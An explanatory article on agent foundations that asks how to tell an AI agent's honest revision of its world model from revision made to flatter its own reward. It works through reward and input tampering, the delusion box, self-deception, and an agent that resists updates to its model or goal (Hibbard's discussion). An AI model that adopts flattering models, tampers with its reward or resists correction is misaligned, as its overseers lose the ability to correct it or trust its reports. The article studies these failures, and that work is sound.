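# Telling legitimate revision of an agent's world model from revision that serves its own reward

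## What it means for an agent to change its model, and why some changes are suspect

An agent, in artificial intelligence and decision theory, is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. To choose well it needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to infer the state of its surroundings and predict the effects of its actions. Agents that learn revise their world models all the time, and a capable enough agent may replace its model with a better one of a different form. Much of its improvement comes from this ability. But an agent that uses its own model to judge its success can raise its score either by acting better or by adopting a model that gives a higher estimate of that success.

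Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically, asks how to tell legitimate revisions of a world model from self-serving ones. A revision is legitimate if the agent makes it because the new model is more accurate or more useful for prediction. It is self-serving if the agent makes it because the new model gives a higher utility or reward, whether or not it is accurate. Both definitions depend on the agent's reason for the change, and neither guarantees a good or a bad result. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of "knowledge contamination", in which an automated revision process takes in biased or planted evidence and the model gets worse unnoticed. This can happen even when reward plays no part in the revision. An agent that chooses a model for its higher utility or reward may also, by luck, choose an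 accurate one.

Researchers have tried to tell legitimate revision from self-serving revision by looking at five things: the evidence, the model and goal the agent holds before the change, the agent's power to steer its own learning, the meaning of its goal, and tests it does not control.

### A robot and its world model

Suppose a household robot has to keep the floors of a flat clean. Its camera shows only the patch of floor ahead, and its memory holds what it has seen and done. Its world model uses both to infer which rooms are dirty now and to predict what will happen if the robot cleans the hall before the kitchen. The belief state is the model's summary of what the history so far implies about the present, such as a probability of 0.3 that the hall is dirty and 0.8 that the kitchen is. The architecture is the form of the model, which consists of its variables (say, one for each room),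 the structure that links them and the method by which it learns. The architecture does not include the values that the robot learns within that form, such as how fast the hall gets dirty.

A utility function represents what an agent pursues by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose the robot's utility is the share of the floor that is clean in the evening, from 0 to 1. Reward is the score the robot receives as it acts. In this case, a small program gives it a point whenever the camera shows clean floor. Utility and reward can differ because the program also gives points for floor that only looks clean.

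The usual formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, the environment has hidden states x, actions a and observations o. T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′, and O(o | x) is the probability of observing o in state x. A reward function R scores outcomes, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent never observes x directly, so it keeps a belief about x, which it updates from its last action and newest observation. The reward function and the planner sit outside the world model, though both depend on its output.

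That dependence is where the trouble starts. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define the value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) as the utility that the agent expects from following it. The expectation runs over every environment ν that the agent considers possible, weighted by its degree of belief ξ(ν). Written out, that is:

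V(π) = Σ ξ(ν) · u(π, ν)

Here u(π, ν) is the utility that the policy would bring if ν were the true environment. Suppose the robot considers two environments, one in which dirt returns quickly and one in which it returns slowly, and a policy that would achieve a utility of 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the robot splits its belief evenly, the policy has a value of 0.5. If it shifts its belief to 0.1 for the first environment and 0.9 for the second, the value of the same policy rises to 0.74, although the floor is no cleaner. In ordinary planning, the agent holds the belief ξ fixed and searches over π. An agent that can also choose ξ, or the set of environments ξ covers, can search over those choices too.

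*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that goal-directed agents must acquire a world model to reach a given degree of behavioural flexibility, and it gives an algorithm that recovers the model with bounded error. Avoiding the problem by building agents without a world model therefore looks unpromising for any agent that is fairly general.

### Three things an agent could corrupt

The robot can cheat in at least three ways, and most of the literature concerns two of them. It could rewrite the scoring program so that every patch of floor earns a point. It could feed the program false observations. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and so turns its sensors towards the clean parts of the room. Or it could adopt a model in which dirt that it cannot see disappears by itself, without touching the program or the camera.

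In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call changing the scoring rule "reward function tampering" and changing what the rule receives "input tampering". They illustrate input tampering with a grid world where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and can add a fake diamond to its own view by visiting a certain tile. The extreme case is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. They distinguish belief tampering from both and compare it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its user the belief that the world is perfect. In their view, an agent that plans with its current beliefs has no incentive to tamper with them.

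The third target, the model, gets less attention than the other two. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short reference post, distinguishes four things that people confuse, but tampering with the model is not one of them. The four are gaming a badly specified goal, tampering with the inputs to the reward function, tampering with the function itself, and writing directly to the reward signal. Tampering with the model is arguably harder to police than any of these, because a robot has good reasons to revise its model every day. It seldom has a good reason to rewrite its scoring program or tape pictures to its lens, so an inspector who finds either has found something wrong.

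In a related failure, which involves no revision, a planner may find plans that score well only because its model is wrong about them. The remedy is to revise the model to correct those errors. Everitt and colleagues call this failure cheating the world model, and they argue that the incentive for it depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the agent is the planner alone, the model is part of its environment and the planner gains by exploiting the model's errors, whereas an agent made up of both planner and model has no such incentive. They expect the failure to be relatively benign, since an agent that plans on false predictions is usually just ineffective.

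### From updating a probability to replacing the architecture

The smallest revision changes a number. The robot gives the hall a 0.3 chance of being dirty. Its dirt sensor fires nine times in ten on a dirty floor and one time in ten on a clean one. When the sensor fires, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the chance to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. It has learned something without adding a variable to its model. It also adds no variable when it adjusts its estimate of how fast the hall gets dirty.

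Now the household gets a dog. The model has no variable for a dog, so the robot can only explain the new trails of dirt as a coincidence across several rooms. More data will not help, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent already has. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a system that designs experiments and builds models of mechanisms from the results, therefore monitors its prediction error and prompts a language model to propose new model structures when the error grows too large. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction between reweighting hypotheses in a fixed vocabulary and adding dimensions to the vocabulary.

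Even with perfect reasoning, it is often hard to decide whether to add anything to a model. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a learner whose rules all have the form "yes from some threshold upwards". In one case, an anomaly at input 15 has two explanations. Either the true rule is an interval that stops at 14, which requires a richer family of rules, or the threshold rule is right and 15 is an isolated exception. The two explanations first disagree at input 16. Before seeing it, an ideal reasoner assigns a probability of 0.71 to the richer rules and 0.21 to the exception. So an agent that patches its rule with an exception and one that expands its family of rules can both be acting reasonably on the same evidence.

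Some systems expand their models routinely. The robot controller in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) starts with 256 or 512 internal variables, depending on the benchmark, adds a fixed number with each new task, and learns which of them the task needs.

The largest revisions replace the architecture. Chu and colleagues borrow the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between a research programme's hard core and its protective belt of adjustable assumptions. In a learning system, the core corresponds to the architecture and its built-in biases, and the belt to the learned parameters. Training mostly adjusts the belt. If structured errors persist however long the system trains, it may need a new core.

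Permitting only small revisions would be cautious but would severely handicap the agent, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of possible worlds and rules them out one by one. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so the truth is missing from its collection at the outset and it has to make updates that do not fit the Bayesian scheme. The paper leaves open how such an agent could be sure that the changes it makes to itself are helpful and preserve its original goals.

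Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a household robot that can add objects, attributes and the effects of actions to its model as it works. When told to defrost food for 40 seconds, it guessed that one press of a microwave button adds ten seconds. The display rose by five, so the robot corrected its model and finished the job. In their simulations, planners that could not expand their models failed consistently. Planners that expanded their models but treated each guess as fact did better, and those that treated guesses as uncertain and checked them did better still. These results support adding to a model, but they provide little evidence about replacing one, since the robot kept the same symbolic planning language throughout.

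The clearest measurements of what replacing a model can gain come from language models, where the transformer, which relates all the pieces of a passage to one another at once, replaced the LSTM, a network that reads a text one piece at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. A designer who had allowed learning but forbidden new architectures would have lost more with every increase in scale. But people made that replacement, and its value to them does not show that an agent could be trusted to choose its own.

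### Drift, hacking and the cost of curing either

A change to an agent's world model can change what the agent effectively pursues, even if its stated goal stays the same. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of change. Motivation drift is a change in what the agent values, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift is a change in how the agent interprets the world while its values stay the same. For example, someone who protects pets and comes to count cows as pets will start to protect cows. In motivation hacking and representation hacking, the agent deliberately edits its values or its representations, respectively, to make its goals easier to satisfy.

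Representation drift and representation hacking both change the world model, but they differ in purpose. This distinction is close to the one between legitimate and self-serving revision, but even an entirely honest revision can redirect the goal. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model records 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from one model to the other, a reward function that uses these numbers will encourage the opposite behaviour, though the world has not changed and both models are equally accurate. In the worst case, called an ontological crisis, the agent discovers that its goal refers to things its new model does not contain.

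Herd and colleagues argue that hard-wiring a goal remedies one kind of goal change, motivation drift, but worsens another, representation drift. The goal's wording stays fixed while the agent's concepts keep changing, and the agent doesn't use its intelligence to work out what the wording was for. People seem to cope with representation drift because value spreads by association. A Christian who loses the faith often goes on helping the poor, since helping has by then become worthwhile in its own right. A machine with the same flexibility copes better with drift, but value can also spread from real things to convincing imitations, which invites hacking. Making the agent predict the results of each action and judge them by its present goals can discourage hacking. That takes far more computation than relying on learned associations, and an agent that had to do it for every line of thought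 might be too slow to compete.

The argument is informal. It rests on analogies with human psychology, without a model or experiment, and it supports "tends to worsen" better than "must worsen". Herd and colleagues suggest that the last trade-off would be softened by a hybrid in which associations guide the agent's thinking and full prediction governs its actions. The conflict between fixed goals and changing concepts seems the strongest part of the argument, because it requires only that the agent keep learning after someone has written down its goal.

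Their main example of representation hacking doesn't fit the definition neatly. An agent that values fluffy bunnies builds a virtual environment full of simulated ones instead of looking after real animals. This corrupts the agent's observations as much as its model. The model could even stay perfectly accurate, correctly predicting that the simulator will keep showing bunnies. They also mention belief systems such as Buddhism that teach people to reinterpret events. This example fits better, but they concede that such reinterpretation probably shades into changing one's motivations. In a pure case, the agent would change only what it infers from its sensors, leaving the sensors and its goal untouched.

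### Four candidate models

For example, suppose the cleaning robot uses model A and is considering three replacements. The figures below are invented and kept small to make the arithmetic easy.

| Model | How it differs from A | Description length (bits) | Cost of encoding the record (bits) | Utility it forecasts for its own best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | – | 10 | 20 | 0.4 |
| B (flattering) | Alters one number, so that dirt out of sight soon disappears by itself | 10 | 30 | 0.9 |
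| C (new architecture) | Tracks the people and the dog as they move about, in place of separate rooms | 14 | 12 | 0.7 |
| D (rival) | Keeps the rooms and adds a variable for the day of the week | 12 | 18 | 0.8 |

The description length is the number of bits it takes to write the model down. The number of bits it takes to encode the record measures how badly the model fits what the robot has seen and done. An event to which the model gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with probability one half takes one bit and an event with probability one eighth takes three. Each extra bit halves the probability of the record. The record is about a thousand times less probable under B than under A, because the robot keeps going back to rooms that are clean according to B and finding dirt. It is 256 times more probable under C than under A, and four times more probable under D.

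The last column shows the forecast utility of the best plan under each model. This forecast is higher under B, C and D than under A. With C, the robot can predict where the dirt will fall and wait until the dog has been through, and with D it can save its battery for the heavy days. With B, the best plan is to tidy the visible floor and leave the rest, which B predicts will vanish. A rise in expected reward is therefore not enough to show that a revision is self-serving. A robot that refused every revision with a higher forecast would always keep A, while one that always took the highest forecast would choose B. The size of the change does not show whether a revision is self-serving either, since B changes a single number and C replaces the whole architecture.

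The same pattern appears in a robot that Xiao and colleagues built. When the robot's world model offers no way to complete a task, a language model proposes the facts that would make the task possible, such as a zero-sugar drink in the refrigerator. The planner then assumes that each check of these facts will succeed. Every such addition raises the forecast, so judged by the forecast alone, it would look like wishful thinking. But the robot can check its guesses as it acts. In one trial, it opened the refrigerator, picked up a drink, found that it was the wrong kind, dropped the hypothesis and found the right drink on the kitchen island. This safeguard fails when the language model attaches no condition for checking a guess, because the system then takes the guess as true.

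The robot has no figures for the utility each plan would actually achieve, only forecasts, each made with the model being judged. The table also leaves out the robot's motive for changing models. A robot might move from A to D because D fits the record better or because D forecasts twice the utility, and its figures would be the same in either case.

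## First view: let evidence alone choose the model

Keeping utility out of the rule that selects the model is one way to settle the question of motive. On this view, a revision is legitimate if the agent compares candidate models only by how well they fit its record and how plausible they were before the record began. A robot that follows this rule cannot switch from A to D for the sake of D's higher forecast, because the comparison doesn't use the forecasts.

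The computer scientist Bill Hibbard formalized the view in 2012. He was trying to solve a related problem, the delusion box, where an agent may have an entirely accurate model and still prefer to fool its own sensors. His proposal therefore has one rule for selecting the model and another for what utility should depend on.

### Why an agent with an accurate model would use a delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places the delusion box between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box applies a function d to every observation before it reaches the agent, and the agent supplies the program for d as part of each action. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that always shows the highest possible reward.

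Take an agent whose utility is the reward it observes, from 0 to 1. Let P be its probability that the environment contains a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. By using the box it can expect at least P, since the box pays 1 if it exists. By leaving the box alone it can expect at most r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there is none. So it will use the box no later than when

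P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will switch to using the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will switch at about 91%. Both thresholds are calculated on assumptions that favor honest work, namely that if there is no box, honest work earns the full reward and trying to use a box earns nothing. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as their argument requires.

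The same reasoning covers two other agents. An agent with a goal defined by its observations can fabricate the shortest sequence that meets the goal, and an agent that seeks correct predictions can feed itself something predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it gains most from observations it does not expect and learns little from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but mostly do not give full proofs. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a later formalisation, separates the inner reward from the observed reward and represents delusion as a function from one to the other.

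The reward-seeking agent uses the box because it correctly believes that the box works. Better evidence only makes it more confident. Choosing models by evidence alone therefore doesn't prevent the agent from using the box if its utility depends only on observations.

### Select the model, then compute utility from it

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent select its model before any question of utility arises. Given its history h of actions and observations, it adopts the model

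λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here q is a candidate model, written as a program that can make random choices. P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the length of the program in bits. By Bayes' rule, the chosen model is the one with the highest posterior probability. In Hibbard's illustration, a model outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the probability of the record 1, 0, 1 under that model is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128.

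Only then does the agent compute utility:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The sum runs over the histories z of hidden states that q might have gone through, each weighted by its probability given the record. Utility now depends on what is probably happening in the world, and observations matter as evidence about it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and counts them as reasonably happy. Because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are.

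The designer does not know what variables the learned model will contain, so the utility function starts as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent then has to find the structure in its model that matches this specification.

The view also depends on whether the agent judges a change by looking forward or back. Hibbard proves that an agent that judges changes to its own decision rule by their expected utility will make none, assuming, among other things, that the environment cannot read or rewrite the agent's program and that the agent changes only for a strict gain. He argues that the agent can still adopt a more accurate model, but it has to look back and ask which model better explains the record. It cannot judge the new model by looking forward, because it would have to forecast the results with the less accurate model it already has. For changes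 to the utility function, he has the agent look forward.

### Hibbard's first example

The example is a world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true a step earlier, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent normally sees s and v but never r. It also has a switch, b, called the delusion box, which replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. The agent earns 1 when another of its actions, a, matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise, so it has to keep guessing r.

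The agent learns the model during a training period. While the switch is off, its two true-or-false observations usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two such observations have only four combinations, so they cannot track the position in a seven-step cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been had the switch stayed off. Something the agent does not observe must therefore track the position. Hibbard wrote a short program to try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that the agent will very probably learn them, although a run of coincidences could mislead it.

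Suppose the agent has learned the true rules. If it gives r an even chance of being true, its expected utility is 0.5 whatever it guesses. To do better, it needs a probability for r near 0 or 1. The agent predicts from its model that turning on the switch will hide s and v and make its later estimates of r worse, so it leaves the switch off.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) puts the example agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it stays blind. The first figure seems slightly low. A watching agent has just seen the previous value of s, which is r, so it should be right every time. By the same rules, one blind step lowers its accuracy on the next guess to 0.99, and 70 in a row lower it to about 0.72. The correction slightly strengthens Hibbard's conclusion.

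The proof takes the model as given, so the selection rule has to exclude models that serve the agent's own reward. The agent's expected utility is the probability it gives to its own guess, so a model in which r is always true would give it the maximum expected utility without any need to observe. An agent free to pick its model by expected utility would pick that one. Hibbard's rule rejects it because it either mispredicts v, which copies r a step later, or needs an extra variable to replace r, which makes the model longer.

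In a second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent can see. The variable is redrawn at random every four steps, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. An agent that watches the variable is always right on the three steps when the value stays the same and right half the time when it is redrawn, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a blind agent. If the goal had referred to the observation itself, the agent could have used the switch to make every prediction come true and scored 1.

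### Where the incentive to keep looking runs out

Hibbard says that he argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. He also notes that the incentive to avoid delusion depends on chance. If s never took the wrong value, an agent that had learned the cycle could work out r indefinitely without observing anything, so deluding itself would neither help nor harm it.

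His later answer is that the real universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever stop looking. That conclusion seems hasty, because the loss from looking away depends on how unpredictable the variables in the goal are. An agent with a goal about something that rarely changes would lose very little, and a small saving in battery power could outweigh that loss.

A specification may also match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. The agent then either fails or keeps learning in search of a match. The cleaning robot would face such an ontological crisis if it adopted model C with a goal written in terms of rooms. Even a successful match can mislead the agent if the model is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

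### The rule applied to the four candidates

Maximising P(h | q) · ρ(q) is the same as minimising the number of bits needed to write down the model and then encode the record with it. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle. Applying it to the cleaning robot means adding two columns of the earlier table. The last column below is for a record twice as long that each model fits as well as before.

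| Model | Total bits now | Total bits with twice the record |
|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| B (flattering) | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| C (new architecture) | 14 + 12 = 26 | 14 + 24 = 38 |
| D (rival) | 12 + 18 = 30 | 12 + 36 = 48 |

C wins by four bits, which makes it 16 times as probable as A or D and about 16,000 times as probable as B. If these were the only possible models, C would have a probability of about 0.89. The robot would adopt C and reject B without giving the forecasts any weight, which is a strength of this view.

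### Ties

Suppose the robot has not thought of C. A and D tie at 30 bits, and D forecasts a utility of 0.8 against A's 0.4. If the robot breaks the tie by taking the higher forecast, utility is again influencing which model it chooses. Doing this once does little harm, because D is as well supported as A. But a robot that can generate hundreds of equally supported models and always takes the one with the highest forecast will overestimate how well it will do.

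The robot could keep the model it has. Hibbard adopts this convention for changes to an agent's decision rule, reasoning that there is no point in making an effort for no gain. Applying the convention to models keeps utility out of the choice, but it makes the result depend on which model the robot happened to hold first.

The robot can avoid choosing between A and D by giving them equal weight and rating each plan by its average utility under the two. A plan that works only if D is true then gets only half the credit. Averaging also has better guarantees than picking a single model. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves that picking the model with the fewest total bits eventually gives predictions close to the truth, provided that the true process is among a countable set of candidates. But *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter)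 shows that the bound on how fast these predictions converge is exponentially larger than the bound for averaging. Averaging takes more computation, however, because the agent has to keep many models running.

Many ties are temporary. D's extra variable adds bits only once, while its better fit keeps saving bits as the record grows, so D is two bits ahead of A by the time the record has doubled. The robot can break the tie sooner by checking whether some days of the week really are dirtier.

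Other ties never break, because two models can predict exactly the same observations and still differ in their hidden states, on which utility depends in Hibbard's scheme. Suppose that dust gathers behind a wardrobe where no sensor reaches. A model that leaves out the dust fits the record as well as one that includes it, and is shorter, so the rule picks it and the robot's forecast rises. The revision is legitimate by the definition used here, because utility had no part in it, but the robot is wrong about the dust and no observation will correct it. Hibbard acknowledges in his book that if a shorter program makes the same predictions as the true one, the agent will never select the true one.

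### When leaving utility out makes the agent worse

An old result in control theory suggests that a total ban on using utility to choose a model can be a mistake. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) describes the result, which comes from 1982 work by Kumar and Becker. It concerns an agent that repeatedly adopts the model that best fits its data, breaks ties in a fixed order, and acts as that model recommends. Under a mild condition, the model correctly predicts the results of the actions the agent takes in the long run, but it may still be wrong about the actions the agent has stopped taking.

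Suppose the robot believes that starting in the kitchen earns a reward of 0.4 and starting in the hall earns 0.3, when the hall would really earn 0.7. It always starts in the kitchen and always gets the 0.4 it predicted, so it never sees evidence against its model. In general, the forecast under a settled model equals the reward the agent actually gets, which cannot exceed the best possible reward. Fitting the data alone therefore favours models that are too pessimistic.

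Kumar and Becker's remedy was to put reward into the selection rule. The agent maximises

log-likelihood of the record under θ + α(t) · J(θ)

where θ is a candidate model and J(θ) is the best long-run average reward available if θ is true. The weight α(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than the time t. The bias is strong enough to make the agent try what it has neglected, and as data accumulate it becomes negligible beside the likelihood, as *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains. The agent ends up acting optimally. A rule that openly prefers flattering models can thus reach a better result than a rule based on evidence alone.

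The four candidates show how the bias fades as the record grows. On the present record, D would tie with C if each unit of forecast utility earned a model a bonus of 40 bits. With twice the record, a tie would require a bonus of 100 bits per unit.

The result is weaker evidence against the view than it seems, for two reasons. First, the preference for high reward does not have to be part of how the agent chooses its model. Hung and colleagues study linear bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and the expected reward is a weighted sum of each option's known features. They show that the reward-biased method picks the same option as an agent that uses an ordinary estimate, with no reward bias, and adds a bonus for options it knows little about. In that setting, at least, the agent can explore without biasing its model toward high reward.

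The other reason is that in Kumar and Becker's setting, the agent sees the state of the system and can tell when a forecast fails, so optimism does no lasting harm. A robot that acted on Model B, however, would seldom look where B is wrong. When utility depends on hidden states, an agent may never test its optimistic model.

### The prior and the description language

A model's length depends on the language the agent writes it in. A language with a ready-made term for people and pets moving about would make C shorter. Hibbard recommends such terms to speed up the search, and counts each use of a built-in function towards a program's length, but not the function's definition. An agent that could edit its own language could therefore add a short term for "dirt out of sight disappears", which would favour models that resemble B without putting utility into the selection rule.

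The usual reply is that the choice of language should stop mattering given enough data, because translating from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the record. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this reply does not work for real agents. It holds for an ideal prior over all programs, which no computer can calculate. Any prior that a computer can calculate gives zero probability to some computable pattern, and two such priors may rule out different patterns. Agents that start from them may disagree forever, and the same evidence can even increase their disagreement.

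An agent that acts can go wrong even with the ideal prior. AIXI, a theoretical agent, weighs every computable environment by its description length and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad choice of language for these descriptions can make AIXI misbehave drastically, because it explores too little to correct its initial bias. Extra exploration helps, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which cites Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a model at random according to its posterior probability and acts on it for a while. One could also require a "natural" language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that attempts to define one only move the choice to some other reference language. A related problem arises when the agent considers only a small family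 of models. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves for one such family that the model with the best overall fit can favour the worse of two actions, even with unlimited data.

These results do not undermine the ban on utility, but they show that it is incomplete. Someone has to choose the language before the comparison starts, and the agent should not be free to change it to favor the models it prefers.

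### Stopping the search at a convenient model

The rule requires the agent to find the best of all possible models. Hibbard proves that this search is finite for the programs he uses. A program that simply replays the record sets an upper limit on length, because longer programs cannot beat it. But the number of programs below that limit grows exponentially with the length of the record, so a real agent has to stop searching early.

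Suppose the robot compares A with D, finds that they tie, sees D's forecast of 0.8 and stops. It never reaches C, which fits the record far better but forecasts only 0.7. If D had forecast 0.2, the robot would have kept looking. Each comparison used only evidence, but the choice of when to stop was self-serving. People do something similar when they double-check a bank statement only if it disappoints them. The rule therefore has to cover the whole search, with an order and a budget that do not depend on the forecasts.

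Hibbard's book describes a design that would help, in which one agent only learns a model and takes no actions in the world. Simpler agents interact with people and supply the actions in the first agent's record. The first agent's score depends only on that past record and the model it selects, so it cannot gain by reporting an inaccurate model. A second agent then uses the model to act. But the second agent has to keep relearning its model as its own record grows, so the separation protects the initial model better than it protects later revisions.

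### Why the agent has to keep updating

Hibbard argues against permanently freezing an agent's model, even though this would avoid all these risks. A model learned from a limited record with limited computing power is an approximation, and so is any utility function computed from it. If the agent stops updating its model, neither will become more accurate, and the agent will always pursue an early, rough version of what its designers meant.

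The agent may nevertheless want to remove these updates. It plans for utility as it currently computes it, and it may foresee that an update will lead it to pursue something else. It would then see the update as a loss to prevent. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, because the updates are part of the agent's design, not actions it chose for their utility. So a rule that lets evidence alone select the model also needs protection from the planner that uses the model.

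Holding the goal fixed and updating it both create problems. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent whose goal comes from human values that it learns. If the agent keeps relearning those values, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. If it evaluates its actions by values from a single date but its design keeps moving that date forward, it has a reason to remove the part of its design that moves the date. Hibbard's solution is to keep relearning and to give zero value to past actions that raised the score by changing people's values. He does not expect a proof that this will prevent such actions in future, and suggests estimating the probability that it will.

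## Second view: judge each change by the model and goal held now

An agent that resists an update because it would harm its current goal can resist a flattering model for the same reason. The second view makes this into a test called current-model evaluation. The agent uses its current model to predict the consequences of a proposed change, scores them by its current goal, and makes the change only if the score improves. A self-serving revision fails this test because it scores well only when judged by the revised model.

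Suppose the cleaning robot, still using model A, considers switching to B. It predicts that with B it would tidy the visible floor and leave the rest. According to A, dirt out of sight stays where it is, so the robot expects a utility of 0.20 from B's plan, against 0.40 from A's. It also predicts that after the switch it would expect 0.9, but it regards that future estimate as mistaken. The robot can reject B because it would leave the floors dirty, without having to keep forecasts out of the choice of model, which Hibbard's proposal requires.

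### Predicting a false belief without holding it

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a LessWrong post by JGWeissman (2010), describes an agent with a function that computes the utility of the world from what the agent currently knows. The agent can either improve the world somewhat or make itself falsely believe that the world is already very good. It will deceive itself if it picks the option after which it expects the function to return the highest number, but it will improve the world if it applies the function now to the result it expects from each option. With the robot's figures, the first method compares 0.9 for self-deception with 0.4 for improving the world, and the second compares 0.2 with 0.4.

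In the comments on *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, one reader objected that a rational agent could never notice the option of deceiving itself, because it would have to infer both that the option leads to a bad outcome and that it leads to a good one. The reader added that a typical AI system cannot tell a true fact from a believed one, because it believes whatever is in its knowledge base. If its goal is for some statement to be true, it can achieve the goal by writing the statement there. Another reader replied that there is no contradiction, because the agent needs to infer only that the outcome will be bad and that its future self will believe it is good.

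The reply seems right, but it applies only to agents that can represent their own beliefs as part of the world. A robot whose model covers only rooms and dirt cannot predict what it would believe after adopting B.

In another exchange on the forum, a sceptic argued that an agent knows the world only through its map, so for the agent, achieving a goal can only mean that the map comes to show the goal achieved. The sceptic saw no reason why an agent able to alter its map would not do so. The sceptic's opponent answered that the agent wants the world itself to have certain properties, and that its present map includes information about how accurate its later maps would be. The agent can therefore predict that a later map would wrongly show high utility. The sceptic asked for a formal specification, and wondered how a model of the world could contain the agent, which contains the model, and so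 on.

Each side described a program that someone could write. But the opponent assumes that the present map is the more accurate one. When it isn't, the same reasoning leads the agent to dismiss a correct map as an error.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) builds the test into a design for a program that can rewrite all of its own code. Everitt and colleagues suggest Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent tampering with its own reward function.

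The machine starts with one routine that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The search routine proposes rewrites and looks for a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

where u is the present utility function. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the search routine. A variant also accepts rewrites that provably do no harm.

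Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already counts every better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that waiting is not worthwhile. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that this one makes possible. Schmidhuber concludes from this that each rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better when judged by the old one.

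The machine's model of the world lies partly in its axioms about the environment, which may, for example, limit the environment to a certain set of probability distributions. If these axioms agree with model A, the machine will never prove that adopting B is useful. It will also never prove that adopting an accurate model is useful if that model conflicts with the axioms. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and answers that people could not do much with such an improvement either. That answer seems too quick, because people often adopt a theory that their earlier assumptions excluded. The machine's proofs may concern expected utility, so they do not require certainty about the world, but they do require axioms that allow for what the world turns out to be like.

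Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of the rewards the machine receives as input. He notes that in some environments the machine could maximise this sum by triggering the same pleasurable signal forever, and might then delete most of its software. Judging changes by the present goal doesn't prevent this when that goal is to maximise the reward signal.

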